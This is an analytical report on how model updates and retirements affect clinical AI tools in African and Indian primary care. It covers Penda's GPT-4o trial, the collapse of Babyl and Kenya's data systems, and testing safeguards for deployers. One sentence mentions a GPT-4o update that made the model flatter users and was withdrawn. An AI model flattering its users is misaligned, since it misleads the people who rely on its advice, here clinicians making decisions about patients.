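The panel also rated 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice justified in only 284. The independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

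Bilal Mateen, the senior author, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. He told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in patient outcomes. Enrolling that many at the Penda trial's pace would take more than three years, and no GPT-4o snapshot will have been available for longer than about 29 months. The Penda network has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a trial that enrolled every patient and relied on routine records could be much faster, but it would lose most of the careful follow-up by phone.

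### Which GPT-4o, and for how long

The trial team published its full prompt and kept it under version control, so readers can see exactly which instructions the model received. The model is harder to identify, because the paper's "May 2025 release" matches none of the three snapshots listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, all from 2024.

The date may be a mistake for May 2024, or it may refer to a change Penda made to its own software. Penda may also have used the plain alias gpt-4o, which points to the August 2024 snapshot, the version OpenAI names for the earlier study. Penda is less likely to have used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT, because it does not support the API feature that forces answers into a fixed format, although a prompt can request the format without it. The August 2024 snapshot seems the most probable, but only Penda or OpenAI could confirm it.

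Which model Penda used affects what the trial measured. Enrolment began in April, so if a new model did arrive in May, the result is an average over two models. If Penda used chatgpt-4o-latest, the trial's first week coincided with the update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew at the end of April. Nothing in the paper suggests that either happened, but an exact model identifier would have ruled both out.

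The model's retirement date also depends on which snapshot the trial used. The team enrolled its last patient on 16 July 2025, submitted the paper on 16 December and had it accepted on 2 June 2026. OpenAI will retire the August and November snapshots on 14 January 2027, about 18 months after enrolment ended and seven months after acceptance. If the trial used the May 2024 snapshot, the model is probably already unavailable, because OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

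None of these steps was unusually slow. Researchers running a trial have to follow up patients, have experts judge the outcomes and go through peer review, and skipping these steps would make the evidence worse. But the first clinics to read the results had only about half a year left to use the model tested.

Penda has not said publicly which model AI Consult uses now. Michigan Public reported in July 2026 that clinicians were still using the tool, but it named only the model from the trial. Penda may have already switched from that model. Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Any clinic that adopts it after 14 January will start with a model that the trial did not test, unless it can arrange special access to GPT-4o.

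### Does the result carry over to a new model?

Agweyu and colleagues accept that performance depends on the model version. They expect newer versions to reason better and have better safety filters, so they describe their findings as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". On this view, the trial gives a conservative estimate of what a later model would achieve.

There is a good case for applying these results to a successor model without a new trial. The panel approved of nine in ten red alerts, but clinicians fully followed only one in five, so GPT-4o's advice does not seem to have been the tool's main limitation. A successor that gave equally good advice, in the same place on the screen and to the same staff, would probably have a similar effect. If every new model needed its own trial, the results would usually arrive when that model was close to retirement,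 and clinics would have to use old models or none. Agweyu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as support from "an almost identical tool", and most readers would accept that.

The case against applying the trial's results to a replacement model starts with the lack of a demonstrated benefit to patients. Clinics most want to carry over the safety finding, but it depends heavily on the model. The figure of 42 unsafe alerts in 1,000 reflects which visits GPT-4o interrupted and how it worded its alerts. Another model will interrupt different visits. Even if it is safer on average, it may give bad advice in cases where clinicians have learned to trust the tool.

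The expectation that newer models are better also rests largely on tests from elsewhere. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) point out that models perform differently on African medical questions than on American exam questions, and that test sets reflecting care in poorer settings are still scarce. A higher score on an American exam is therefore a reason to try a new model at Penda, but it cannot replace testing the model there.

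Penda's findings about people and workflow should carry over fairly well to other models. Coaching will still matter, and clinicians will still ignore advice that arrives too late. But each model needs its own measurements of output, such as the share of unsafe alerts, the number of red alerts, the speed and the cost per patient.

Most of these measurements are affordable to repeat for a new model. Speed, cost and the number of alerts come from the system's logs. The safety rating requires physicians to review a large enough sample of alerts. If a new model doubled the share of unsafe red alerts from 4.2% to 8.4%, a panel that rated 1,000 of its alerts would almost certainly detect the change, while a panel that rated 100 would miss it about half the time. Only the effect on patients is unrealistic to measure again for every model.

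### What remains after 14 January

The trial provides useful material for testing a successor model. Besides the prompt, the team has promised to publish the clinical officers' typed notes, with identifying details removed, and GPT-4o's responses and colours. The release will also include the patients' outcomes and the experts' scores for the 2,000 visits reviewed in depth. It is due within 12 months of the paper's publication, which may be after the model is retired. Qualified researchers can request the data earlier.

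With this material, a researcher could send the same notes to GPT-6 Luna and count how often the colour changes. One limit of this comparison is that many of the notes already reflect GPT-4o's advice, because officers edited them in response to its alerts. The researcher could test Luna's response to a given note, but could not find out how the visit would have gone if Luna had been advising from the start.

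Second, GPT-4o may give the same note a different colour on another day, even at the trial's low temperature of 0.1. Researchers can measure this ordinary variation only by running the notes through GPT-4o several times before 14 January.

Penda and its software vendor also offer other organisations a working demonstration copy of AI Consult for $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host. The offer runs for up to three years after publication, until about mid-2029. For most of that time, the copy will have to use a different model from the one in the trial.

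OpenAI will also retire the two models that Korom and colleagues used as graders in the 2025 study, o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on the same day as GPT-4o. The models rated the same visits as the physicians. Their ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' agreed with each other, so the team suggested that checked model ratings could make such studies cheaper. But the models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from the tool, with 19% fewer treatment errors by o3's ratings and 22% fewer by GPT-4.1's, compared with 13% fewer by the physicians'. If Penda used a new grader to rate a new model, a change in the score could come from either one, so it would first have to run the new grader on the old visits.

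### What other studies report about versions

Vague version names are common in this field. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), Obong'o and colleagues studied how Penda's clinicians responded to the first version of AI Consult. They report that Penda added one prompt in September and made no other changes to the tool during the study. But they identify the model only as "GPT4", a name OpenAI used for several snapshots, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model during that time.

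The makers of ASHABot, the assistant for community health workers in India, also describe it as built on GPT-4. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* describes a March 2024 study in Lagos in which doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. They used the free public version, ChatGPT-3.5, through their own devices and accounts. This was realistic, since many health workers use chatbots this way, but the researchers had no way to keep the model version constant.

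A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria shows that reporting the exact model version is easy. Community health extension workers wrote a care plan for each patient, sent it to a model for feedback and could then revise it. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists o1-mini-2024-09-12 as the model snapshot used for all cases.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model whose deprecation OpenAI announced in April 2025 and which it retired on 27 October 2025. The paper came out the following January, so no reader has been able to use the model through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI recommended o4-mini as the replacement, then scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. A clinic that followed OpenAI's recommendations would have had to change models twice within a year.

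The Nigerian prompt shows why each change would need checking. The team had refined it over a long pilot, partly to get short answers that did not depend on too many laboratory tests. A more thorough successor might recommend more tests, which could be good medicine in a hospital but too expensive for these patients.

| Study | Model as reported | Can a reader identify the snapshot? | Status of the model |
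|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, first AI Consult | "GPT4" | No | OpenAI scheduled its last GPT-4 snapshots for shutdown in October 2026 |
| Penda, 2025 study | GPT-4o "from August 2024", according to OpenAI | Yes | Retires on 14 January 2027 |
| Penda, randomised trial | GPT-4o, "May 2025 release" | No | Retired in October 2026 or retires on 14 January 2027, depending on the snapshot |
| Two clinics in Nigeria | o1-mini-2024-09-12 | Yes | Retired on 27 October 2025 |
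| Health workers in Lagos | Free version of ChatGPT-3.5 | No | ChatGPT now uses newer models |

If a study does not identify the model snapshot it tested, its findings are harder to use later, even if they are correct. A clinic that knew it had the same snapshot could rely on the results until the retirement date, but one that cannot tell has to treat its model as untested.

### Has a model update harmed a patient?

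No one has documented a case in which a model update or retirement harmed a patient in a low-resource health service. The studies at Penda and in Nigeria compared care with and without a tool and were not designed to detect the effects of a version change.

The nearest case at Penda involved the software around the model. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the 2025 rollout. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The advice was sound and no model update was involved, but the case shows that a fault between the model and the screen can matter as much as bad advice. A new model would cause that kind of fault if the record system could not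 read its answers.

A second death suggests what patients might lose if a model's retirement left a clinic without its tool. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The system was running in the background and flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see its alerts. Korom and colleagues judge that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. This is one case judged in hindsight, and the later trial did not find significantly better overall outcomes for patients whose clinicians had the tool.

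The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring, because such harm would be hard to detect. If an update raised treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.5% at a network with 1,000 visits a day, there would be about 25 failures a day instead of 20. Most patients whose treatment failed would stay ill, go to a pharmacy or try another clinic. The trial team found such cases by phoning everyone twice, and a clinic that makes no calls would probably never count them.

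A clinic that noticed the rise would still need a record of which model version was used at each visit to link the rise to the model. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks of the 2025 study, and reviewers checked whether AI Consult had caused or could have prevented the harm in each case. That process could in principle catch a harmful update, but only if someone first suspected that a patient's care had gone wrong.

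## What failed health software projects and collapsed vendors show

Health services depended on distant suppliers long before language models existed, and some of those suppliers stopped providing support. In Rwanda, a telemedicine service closed when its British parent company ran out of money. In Kenya, the United States stopped paying for systems that hold national health data. These cases are only indirect evidence about AI models, but they show what patients and staff lost and how much notice they had.

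### A national service that closed within a month

Babyl let Rwandans consult a nurse or doctor by phone, even on a basic handset, according to Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, a promotional page by the team that ran the service. Postelnicu reports in *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government* that Babyl signed the deal in March 2020 and that the national community health insurance scheme would pay for every appointment. By the end of 2022 Babyl had 2.8 million registered users and handled about 4,000 consultations a day, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*.

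The parent company, Babylon, supplied the AI that sorted patients by urgency, and adapted it to Rwanda's diseases and language. Babylon lost $221.4 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023 its rescue deal collapsed, and Rwanda's health minister met Babyl's managing director the same day to make a contingency plan. Two weeks later, in The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023), the managing director said the service continued "without interruption" while the company looked for investors. A former employee told allAfrica that the service stopped around 7 September.

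The ministry advised people to go to their nearest health facility, so they still had somewhere to get care. They mostly lost convenience, privacy and perhaps some quality. Furere, Absolomon and colleagues interviewed 192 patients, health workers and Babyl agents for *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*. Rural users saved about $2 to $3 for each clinic visit they avoided, and women in particular valued asking about reproductive health in private. Babyl did not treat children or chronic diseases, so a patient with diabetes lost little.

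To assess quality of care, researchers sent actors with scripted symptoms of malaria and respiratory infections to Babyl and to ordinary clinics. *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) reports that Babyl's clinicians asked 60% to 100% more questions and ordered 70% fewer unnecessary tests. The results are impressive but cover only two conditions.

*Telemedicine implementation and healthcare utilization in Rwanda* used clinic records to examine the effect of Babyl's closure. Clinics saw fewer patients with several common illnesses after Babyl started. After it closed, the monthly counts began rising again, by one to ten cases a month depending on the illness. This fits with patients returning to clinics, but such small increases could have other causes, and clinic records do not include people who stayed at home.

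Clinics also could not see Babyl's patient records. While the service was still running, one health worker told Furere and colleagues, "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred." A clinic that took over a Babyl patient in September 2023 probably had to start the patient's history from scratch.

Over 600 people worked for Babyl, and the former team now offers to build similar services elsewhere. Rwanda's government has been introducing its own electronic record system and planning a "virtual hospital" in Kigali, according to TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout*. The Gates Foundation's *Irembo Limited* (2025) records a grant of $4.07 million over three years to a Kigali company to support the national telemedicine service. The foundation made the grant in November 2025, more than two years after Babyl closed.

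### Free software on someone else's servers

The United States funded most of Kenya's national health record systems until it froze the money in January 2025 (Muchangi, 2025, *Duale wants health data moved to local servers*). The systems included KenyaEMR, which stores the records of people in HIV care, and Chanjo KE, which tracks vaccinations and vaccine stocks. A government report warned of major risks for services that rely on these data (cited in Mwananchi, *US funding freeze derails Kenya tracking of disease outbreaks*).

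How much Kenya lost is less clear. TechCabal's *Africa’s digital dependency crisis* states that the country could no longer access its health data systems. UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS agency, reported only that the media had described data in the national reporting system as inaccessible. allAfrica's *East Africa* cites UNAIDS as having confirmed the disruption, so the two sources are not independent. Frontline AIDS's *Kenya* uses the milder phrase "disrupted or delayed" for the electronic records platform. Kenyan officials reported losing access to data from March 2025, so some loss seems likely, but these accounts do not show how many clinics it affected or for how long.

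The effect on patients is even harder to determine. Physicians for Human Rights' *The System Is Folding in on Itself* reports that the disruption hampered outbreak detection and follow-up. Willis Akhwale, an adviser to Kenya's End Malaria Council, told Bosibori that systems which tracked medication and flagged high-risk patients were being scaled back or shut down. He feared a rise in drug-resistant tuberculosis and in HIV transmission from mother to child. But the same cuts also eliminated health workers' jobs and left facilities short of money. Jerving's (2025) *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of ‘domino effect’ of US health cuts* describes a health ministry briefing that listed all these problems together. Because they happened at the same time, nobody will be able to say how much of any rise in HIV infections came from the loss of software.

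Kenya's national reporting system runs on DHIS2, free, open-source software that remained available after American funding ended. But to use it, a ministry also needs a server, the administrator passwords, a current copy of the data and people who can maintain the system. In Kenya, much of this depended on the United States.

In May 2025 Kenya's health minister announced a plan to move the systems to local servers. TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* lists seven systems, all developed and maintained with American support. Open-source code makes the move easier, because Kenya does not need a vendor's permission to run DHIS2 elsewhere. But Kenya still has to pay for the servers and hire people to maintain them, and its health budget has lost a large donor.

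### What remained after the pilots

In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry halted new digital health projects that lacked its approval, Zere reports. Donors and charities had been starting small pilots with little coordination, and *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment* explains that the ministry wanted stronger oversight of public and donor spending. The order applied to new projects, so it probably took little care away from patients directly.

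A UNICEF technologist in Uganda welcomed the moratorium in ICTworks' *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, arguing that large aid agencies would have to stop budgeting for software platforms under their own brand. One reader worried that more control from Kampala could weaken groups working locally. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, a review of the literature up to 2015, still found that most projects were small-scale demonstrations that lacked sustainability. Uganda later announced another moratorium on pilots, according to ICTworks.

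Some systems did last. Uganda's mTRAC, which health facilities use to send reports to the government by text message, was still running in 2018, according to SDSN TReNDS's *Data sharing via SMS strengthens Uganda's health system*. It probably helped that mTRAC runs on ordinary phones and sends its data to the health ministry. But one part of mTRAC, U-Report, is a UNICEF platform, so mTRAC's survival is weak evidence that a system can last without its donors.

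Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues reviewed four chatbot pilots, which had mixed outcomes. The Frontier Technologies Hub, which helps partners test new technology, supported all four.

Two of the projects were new to their users. Nena, a chatbot from the charity Population Services International, answered young Kenyans' questions about sex and contraception. It made 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, but the pilot had no record of anyone using one. In Peru, a private clinic tested a chatbot called Avatr with breast cancer patients after surgery. The team could not secure a partnership with the public institutions that serve poorer Peruvians, and it found no language model good enough in Quechua or Aymara.

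The two Nigerian chatbots continued after the pilots. HelpMum already ran a vaccination chatbot on WhatsApp before the Hub became involved, and another funder is now paying to improve and evaluate the new version. The company mDoc had run a service for people with chronic illnesses since 2017. It received a grant from March 2020 to October 2021 to work on Kem, a wellness chatbot, and continued with other partners afterwards. Both were local organisations that already ran a service before the grant. Four pilots are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because these organisations had a reason to maintain the software after the grant ended.

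Although mDoc did not depend on a donor, it still depended on suppliers. It later used GPT-4 to make Kem's answers more flexible, and users preferred these to prewritten ones. If Kem still used GPT-4 when the model's last snapshots reached their shutdown date, mDoc had to move it to another model. The Nena team had decided against generated answers because it doubted it could make them accurate enough. Nena's prewritten answers were limiting and confused some users, but a model update could not change their wording.

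### A rule change on WhatsApp

All four pilot teams concluded that health chatbots should use platforms people already have, such as WhatsApp. Patients then don't have to download an app, but the service depends on another company that can change its terms. In October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it would bar general-purpose AI assistants from its business messaging interface from 15 January 2026. Meta gave about as much notice as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

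The rule applies to AI providers when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", as quoted by 9to5Mac. Meta decides what counts "in its sole discretion". Businesses can keep their own chatbots for specific tasks, according to TechBriefly's *Meta bans general chatbots from WhatsApp Business API* (2025), so a ministry's malaria line would seem to be allowed. ASHABot's status is less clear. It answers a wide range of questions and the language model is its main feature, but it serves a defined group of health workers.

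The rule contains no exemption for health services. A separate WhatsApp clause forbids telemedicine on the platform where local regulations do not allow health information on such systems. TechBriefly names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Latin American assistant Luzia as affected, none of which is a health service. A nurse who asked ChatGPT medical questions through WhatsApp would have lost that channel in January but could still use ChatGPT's app or website.

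Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). By October 2026, its list of these places covered Italy and most other European countries, Brazil and Türkiye, but no country in Africa or South Asia.

For most health chatbots, a change in Meta's prices may matter more than the ban. On 1 October 2026 Meta resumed charging all businesses for service messages, the replies they send within 24 hours of a user's message. Almost all messages from a question-and-answer service are replies of this kind. mDoc had shortened Kem's answers because users struggled with long ones. A team that addresses the same problem by splitting a long answer into three short messages now pays for all three, because Meta charges per message.

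Some services already have a way to reach people besides WhatsApp. Nena also ran on a small website and on Facebook Messenger, although Meta owns Messenger too. mDoc built a menu service for basic phones that does not need WhatsApp.

### What it costs to leave

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier costs so much that staying with a worse or more expensive one seems sensible. The full cost of leaving isn't available for any of these cases, but Rwanda gives a rough idea. The Gates Foundation had put $2.2 million into Babyl, according to Telecare Aware, and its grant for the national telemedicine service is nearly twice that. The difference between the two sums doesn't measure the cost of leaving Babylon, because the new service may do more than Babyl did and the grant need not cover its whole cost. Still, the size of the new grant suggests that replacing a national service costs millions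 of dollars even when the doctors, phone network and insurance scheme are already in place.

Switching to a different language model should be much cheaper. Penda would not have to hire new clinicians or move patient records. An engineer may need a few days to connect the software to the new model, and the larger cost is having doctors test it. Penda is probably more locked in to its record system than to its model, since the record system holds the patients' histories.

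### Several causes for one collapse

Published accounts differ on why Babyl closed. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the closure to the parent company's finances and describes Babyl as successfully integrated into the health system. Furere and colleagues found that Babyl ran alongside the clinics without sharing records, and conclude that this and other implementation problems contributed to its closure.

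The timing suggests that the parent company's troubles caused the closure. Furere and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023, about eight months before the service closed, so their interviewees could not have explained why it did. The interviewees complained about slow registration, missing agents and out-of-stock medicines, but services that survive get such complaints too. The research team also included employees of the public body that manages the insurance scheme and of Irembo, the company that received the Gates Foundation grant. Both organisations have an interest in how Rwanda designs the next service, though that does not make the findings wrong.

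Both explanations may be true. Babyl needed a new owner in August 2023 because Babylon went bankrupt, and it may not have found one in time because of weak finances or poor integration. In a comment on Vota's article, Mark Mugarura, who seems to have worked at Babyl, blames the group's debt and the difficulty of covering costs from telemedicine fees.

Furere and colleagues call Babyl's funding "donor-dependent", which seems doubtful. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, or about 63 cents for each of the 3.5 million consultations that The EastAfrican reports. Babyl had more than 600 staff to pay, so it must have relied mainly on insurance payments and its parent company. A reader who blamed donor dependence would look for a company with commercial backing, which Babyl already had.

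Writers also decide after the event which projects to call failures. *4 Lessons Learned From Global Digital Health AI Chatbot Failures* (Vota, 2025) uses the four Frontier Technologies Hub pilots as examples, although the Hub's review does not call them failures and two of the chatbots are still in development. Vota also writes that such projects don't fail for lack of money, but the review cannot support that claim because it excluded financing.

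To find out whether foreign ownership or short grants make collapse more likely, researchers would have to follow a full set of projects from the start, including the successful ones. Vota's article on Babyl mentions 738 digital health projects in sub-Saharan Africa over a decade, and only a few of them have become well known. The evidence for successes is also weak. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* describes a government telemedicine programme in Morocco that grew from six rural communities in 2018 to 40 by 2021, but the only evaluations were based on practitioners' opinions.

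### How far the comparison with a model goes

When a supplier abandons a program installed on a clinic's own computer, the program usually keeps working at first, with the same dosing table and the same faults. Problems come later, when a disk fails, a new operating system can't run the program, or the national guidelines change. The clinic may have years to find a replacement, and it can compare the old and new programs side by side.

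Abandoned software declines slowly, but a model on a provider's servers stops on a set date or changes while the clinic is using it. Kenya's data systems and Babyl are closer comparisons because they also depended on machines or staff that someone else paid for.

| Event | Warning | What users would notice | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyl closes, September 2023 | About a month after the parent's rescue failed, with assurances that the service would continue | Nobody answers | The nearest clinic |
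| US support for Kenya's data systems ends, 2025 | Little or none | Some data become inaccessible | The open-source code, once the ministry has a server and staff |
| WhatsApp bars general-purpose assistants, January 2026 | About three months | ChatGPT stops replying on WhatsApp | ChatGPT's own app and website, and task-specific chatbots |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, January 2027 | 92 days | Calls fail | Other models, after testing |
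| A provider changes a model without disclosing it | None | Possibly nothing | The same tool, with different answers |

A model's retirement is in some ways not as bad as the older cases suggest. When Babyl closed, patients also lost the care its doctors and nurses provided, whereas Penda's clinicians will still be at work on 15 January. Rwanda waited years for a new national service, but a deployer can choose among several providers' models the day its old one stops.

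These failures also offer little guidance on changes that nobody notices. Everyone knew that Babyl had closed, so patients went elsewhere and the ministry responded. If a model's advice on fever gets slightly worse while its name stays the same, neither patients nor the ministry have a reason to act.

The usual advice to get a copy of the source code does not help much with a rented model either. Penda could own all of AI Consult's source code and still be unable to run GPT-4o. A deployer would have the kind of control Kenya has over DHIS2 only if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, and Kenya's experience suggests that the main difficulty would be securing the machines and the people to run them.

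Other lessons carry over better to AI. Rwanda's ten-year agreement with Babyl lasted only about three and a half years because Babyl's parent company went bankrupt and could not keep it. A long-term promise from an AI provider also depends on the provider's ability to honour it, whatever remedies a contract adds. Running costs need a permanent payer too. Insurance paid for Babyl's consultations but did not make the company viable. For a tool like Penda's, repeated testing is the cost that most needs a permanent payer.

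Local skills matter for the same reason. HelpMum and mDoc could keep improving their chatbots because they had their own teams. A health ministry that leaves its prompt, test questions and passwords with a foreign contractor may end up like Kenya, with the right to use a system but no way to operate it.

An exit plan also depends on what patients can use instead. Babyl's patients could walk to a clinic, although this took time and money. Penda's clinicians can work without AI Consult, but a night-time chatbot may have no staff to take over from it. Its owner therefore has to arrange a phone line or an on-call nurse before the model's retirement date.

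## Safeguards a deployer can run: fixed versions, testing and self-hosting

A phone line or an on-call nurse can take over once a model is no longer available. While the model still works, a deployer can also prepare by using a fixed version, testing the model or self-hosting it. Each of these helps with some kinds of change but does little about others.

| Safeguard | Provider moves an alias | Provider retires the model | Undisclosed change |
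|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Prevents any effect | Helps only until the retirement date | Fixes the weights but not the system around them |
| Acceptance test | Shows whether the new version is good enough | Shows which successor is good enough | Helps only if someone reruns it |
| Shadow mode, staged rollout | Useful while the old snapshot is available | Useful before the retirement date | No help |
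| Change alarm | Detects it | Not needed | Detects some changes |
| Second provider | Offers an alternative | Keeps the tool running | Offers an alternative once someone notices |
| Rules or paper | Rarely needed | Keeps a basic service running | Helps once someone notices |
| Self-hosting | Prevents any effect | Prevents any effect | Leaves only the team's own changes |

No study has tested whether any of these measures protects patients from a model change. The evidence for them comes from ordinary software, test questions and a few health tools.

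### What pinning fixes

Pinning a model version takes an engineer a few minutes, and the clinic is then unaffected when the provider points the alias to a different model. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the pinned GPT-4o snapshot they monitored. But pinning could not protect customers from Anthropic's faults in August 2025, and Google now redirects some version names to newer models.

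Pinning can also make the eventual change larger. A clinic that follows an alias gets each new version, usually untested, while one that pinned the last GPT-4o snapshot and then forgot about it has 92 days to move to a model about two years newer. Pinning is still the better choice if the team tests successors while its version is fixed.

A deployer should also record the model version and settings it pinned. Agweyu and colleagues published their trial's settings, such as the limit on answer length, but left the exact snapshot name unclear. A deployer can save both the settings and the snapshot name with every answer. Without such a log, nobody can later trace a run of bad advice to a version.

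### Requirements, grouped tests and a gate

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how deployers can test rented language models by adapting the way software teams test new components. The deployer first writes down what the tool must do in measurable terms, then groups the test cases by risk and scores each group separately, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. A gate compares the scores with the requirements and blocks the new model if any group falls short. The team can then change the prompt or workflow and test again, or switch to a fallback.

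In their example, a programming assistant might pass the gate only if its database code passes more than 95% of the tests, its structured output always has the right format, and its code never breaks a security rule.

The team tried the method on seven of Anthropic's Claude models with 25 coding prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and database queries mostly kept working across models, but structured output often broke. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function passed every test on Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test the next, which the team took as a sign of an undisclosed change. Chance could explain it just as well, because code that fails one time in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

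This trial is weak evidence for health services. It included no medical questions, and the team entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, which does not show the exact version. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition and had no principled way to decide whether 25 prompts covered enough. They also did not test whether a gate prevents bad releases in practice.

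*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared two small open-weight Google models for an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The older model, Gemma 3n, scored higher than Gemma 4 on HealthBench, a general medical benchmark with physician-written marking criteria. But on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, an automated grader marked between 4 and 15 of Gemma 3n's answers as dangerous, depending on the prompt, and at most one of Gemma 4's. A team that relied on HealthBench would have chosen the model with more answers marked dangerous.

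Ren chose Gemma 4, although with the original prompt it answered a third of the Kenyan questions by telling the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor. A new prompt cut that share to 3%. A longer prompt that added the steps of a consultation raised Gemma 3n's dangerous answers from 4 to 15 but left Gemma 4's at zero. Outside medicine, Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, also found that adding general rules to the prompt cut one model's passes on a test of sourced answers from 26 out of 30 to 9. A deployer therefore has to test the model and the prompt together.

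In Ren's evaluation, a second AI model rather than a doctor checked the answers that the grader had marked as dangerous, and Ren lacks the clinical expertise to confirm that the second model was right. A planned field test did not go ahead, so MAM-AI remains a prototype.

A gate gives a deployer fewer options when the provider retires a model. Chishti and colleagues assume that a deployer can refuse an update and keep the old model, but Penda cannot keep GPT-4o on the ordinary API after 14 January. Penda can use its gate only to choose a successor, or to decide whether to run the clinics without AI Consult until a successor passes.

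### A test set for maternal health

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of grouped tests in a health service. The researchers built a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women in India who write in English, Hindi or Assamese. Their health partners wrote 150 patient profiles and marked each as an immediate emergency, a case for same-day care or a question the chatbot could safely answer.

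The chatbot recognised 78 of the 90 urgent cases, or 86.7%. It recognised 43 of the 45 immediate emergencies but only 35 of the 45 same-day cases. It also raised false alarms in 9 of the 60 ordinary cases. Results were similar in all three languages.

The team also replayed 781 real questions from users of an existing service and found a fault that the 150 profiles had not exposed. The emergency messages existed only in English, so a woman who described heavy bleeding in Hindi could have received a reply she couldn't read.

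The table below applies Chishti and colleagues' method to a service of this kind. Several of the cases come from Jha and colleagues, but the pass marks are only illustrative.

| Risk group | Test case | Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | Severe headache and blurred vision in pregnancy | Tells her to seek emergency care now | Misses no emergency that the old version caught |
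| Doses | Benzathine penicillin for an adult with early syphilis | Gives 2.4 million units, as in the guideline | No wrong doses |
| Referral | Mild back pain at 24 weeks | Gives advice without sending her to hospital | No more false alarms than before |
| Language | The headache question in mixed Hindi and English, with a spelling mistake | Gives the same advice in her language | No wider gap from English than before |
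| Local rules | "Will it be a boy?" | Declines to guess the baby's sex | Every answer |
| Output format | Any case | Returns the colour exactly as the record system expects | Every answer |

The danger-sign group compares the new version with the old one, instead of requiring that it miss no emergencies, because that requirement would have blocked Jha and colleagues' own chatbot. A ban on unsafe advice would also have blocked GPT-4o at Penda, where doctors judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

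Local health workers are the best source of test cases. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded 5,609 usable questions in three weeks. In Kenya, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 scenarios for *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026).

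Real users also make typing mistakes. In *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, Kumar, Reddy and Reddy turned 509 questions based on Indian training manuals into 48,828 variants with typos, split words and rephrasing. On average, the models returned a no-answer response 12% to 17% more often for the variants, even though the documents contained the answer. A deployer can generate such variants automatically and check whether a new model handles them as well as the old one.

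A team that adjusts its prompt until every test case passes may have fitted the prompt to those cases. It should set some cases aside and use them only for the final check.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose doctors find no unsafe answers in 300 independent test cases. If the true rate of unsafe answers is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

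(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

So one in every hundred answers could still be unsafe despite the clean result. At AI Consult's 8,000 calls a day, that would be 80 unsafe answers.

Smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. Experts found no serious safety problems in 59 of the chatbot answers that Jha and colleagues gave them, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such problems at 6.1%, by a slightly stricter method. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline diagnostic assistant from Uganda that listed the right diagnosis among its top three suggestions in all ten test cases. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 72% to 100%.

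Repeated runs don't replace new cases. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 answers but covers only 30 medical situations. Repeats are useful for finding answers that vary between runs, though if an answer is wrong one time in ten, three runs will miss the error 73% of the time.

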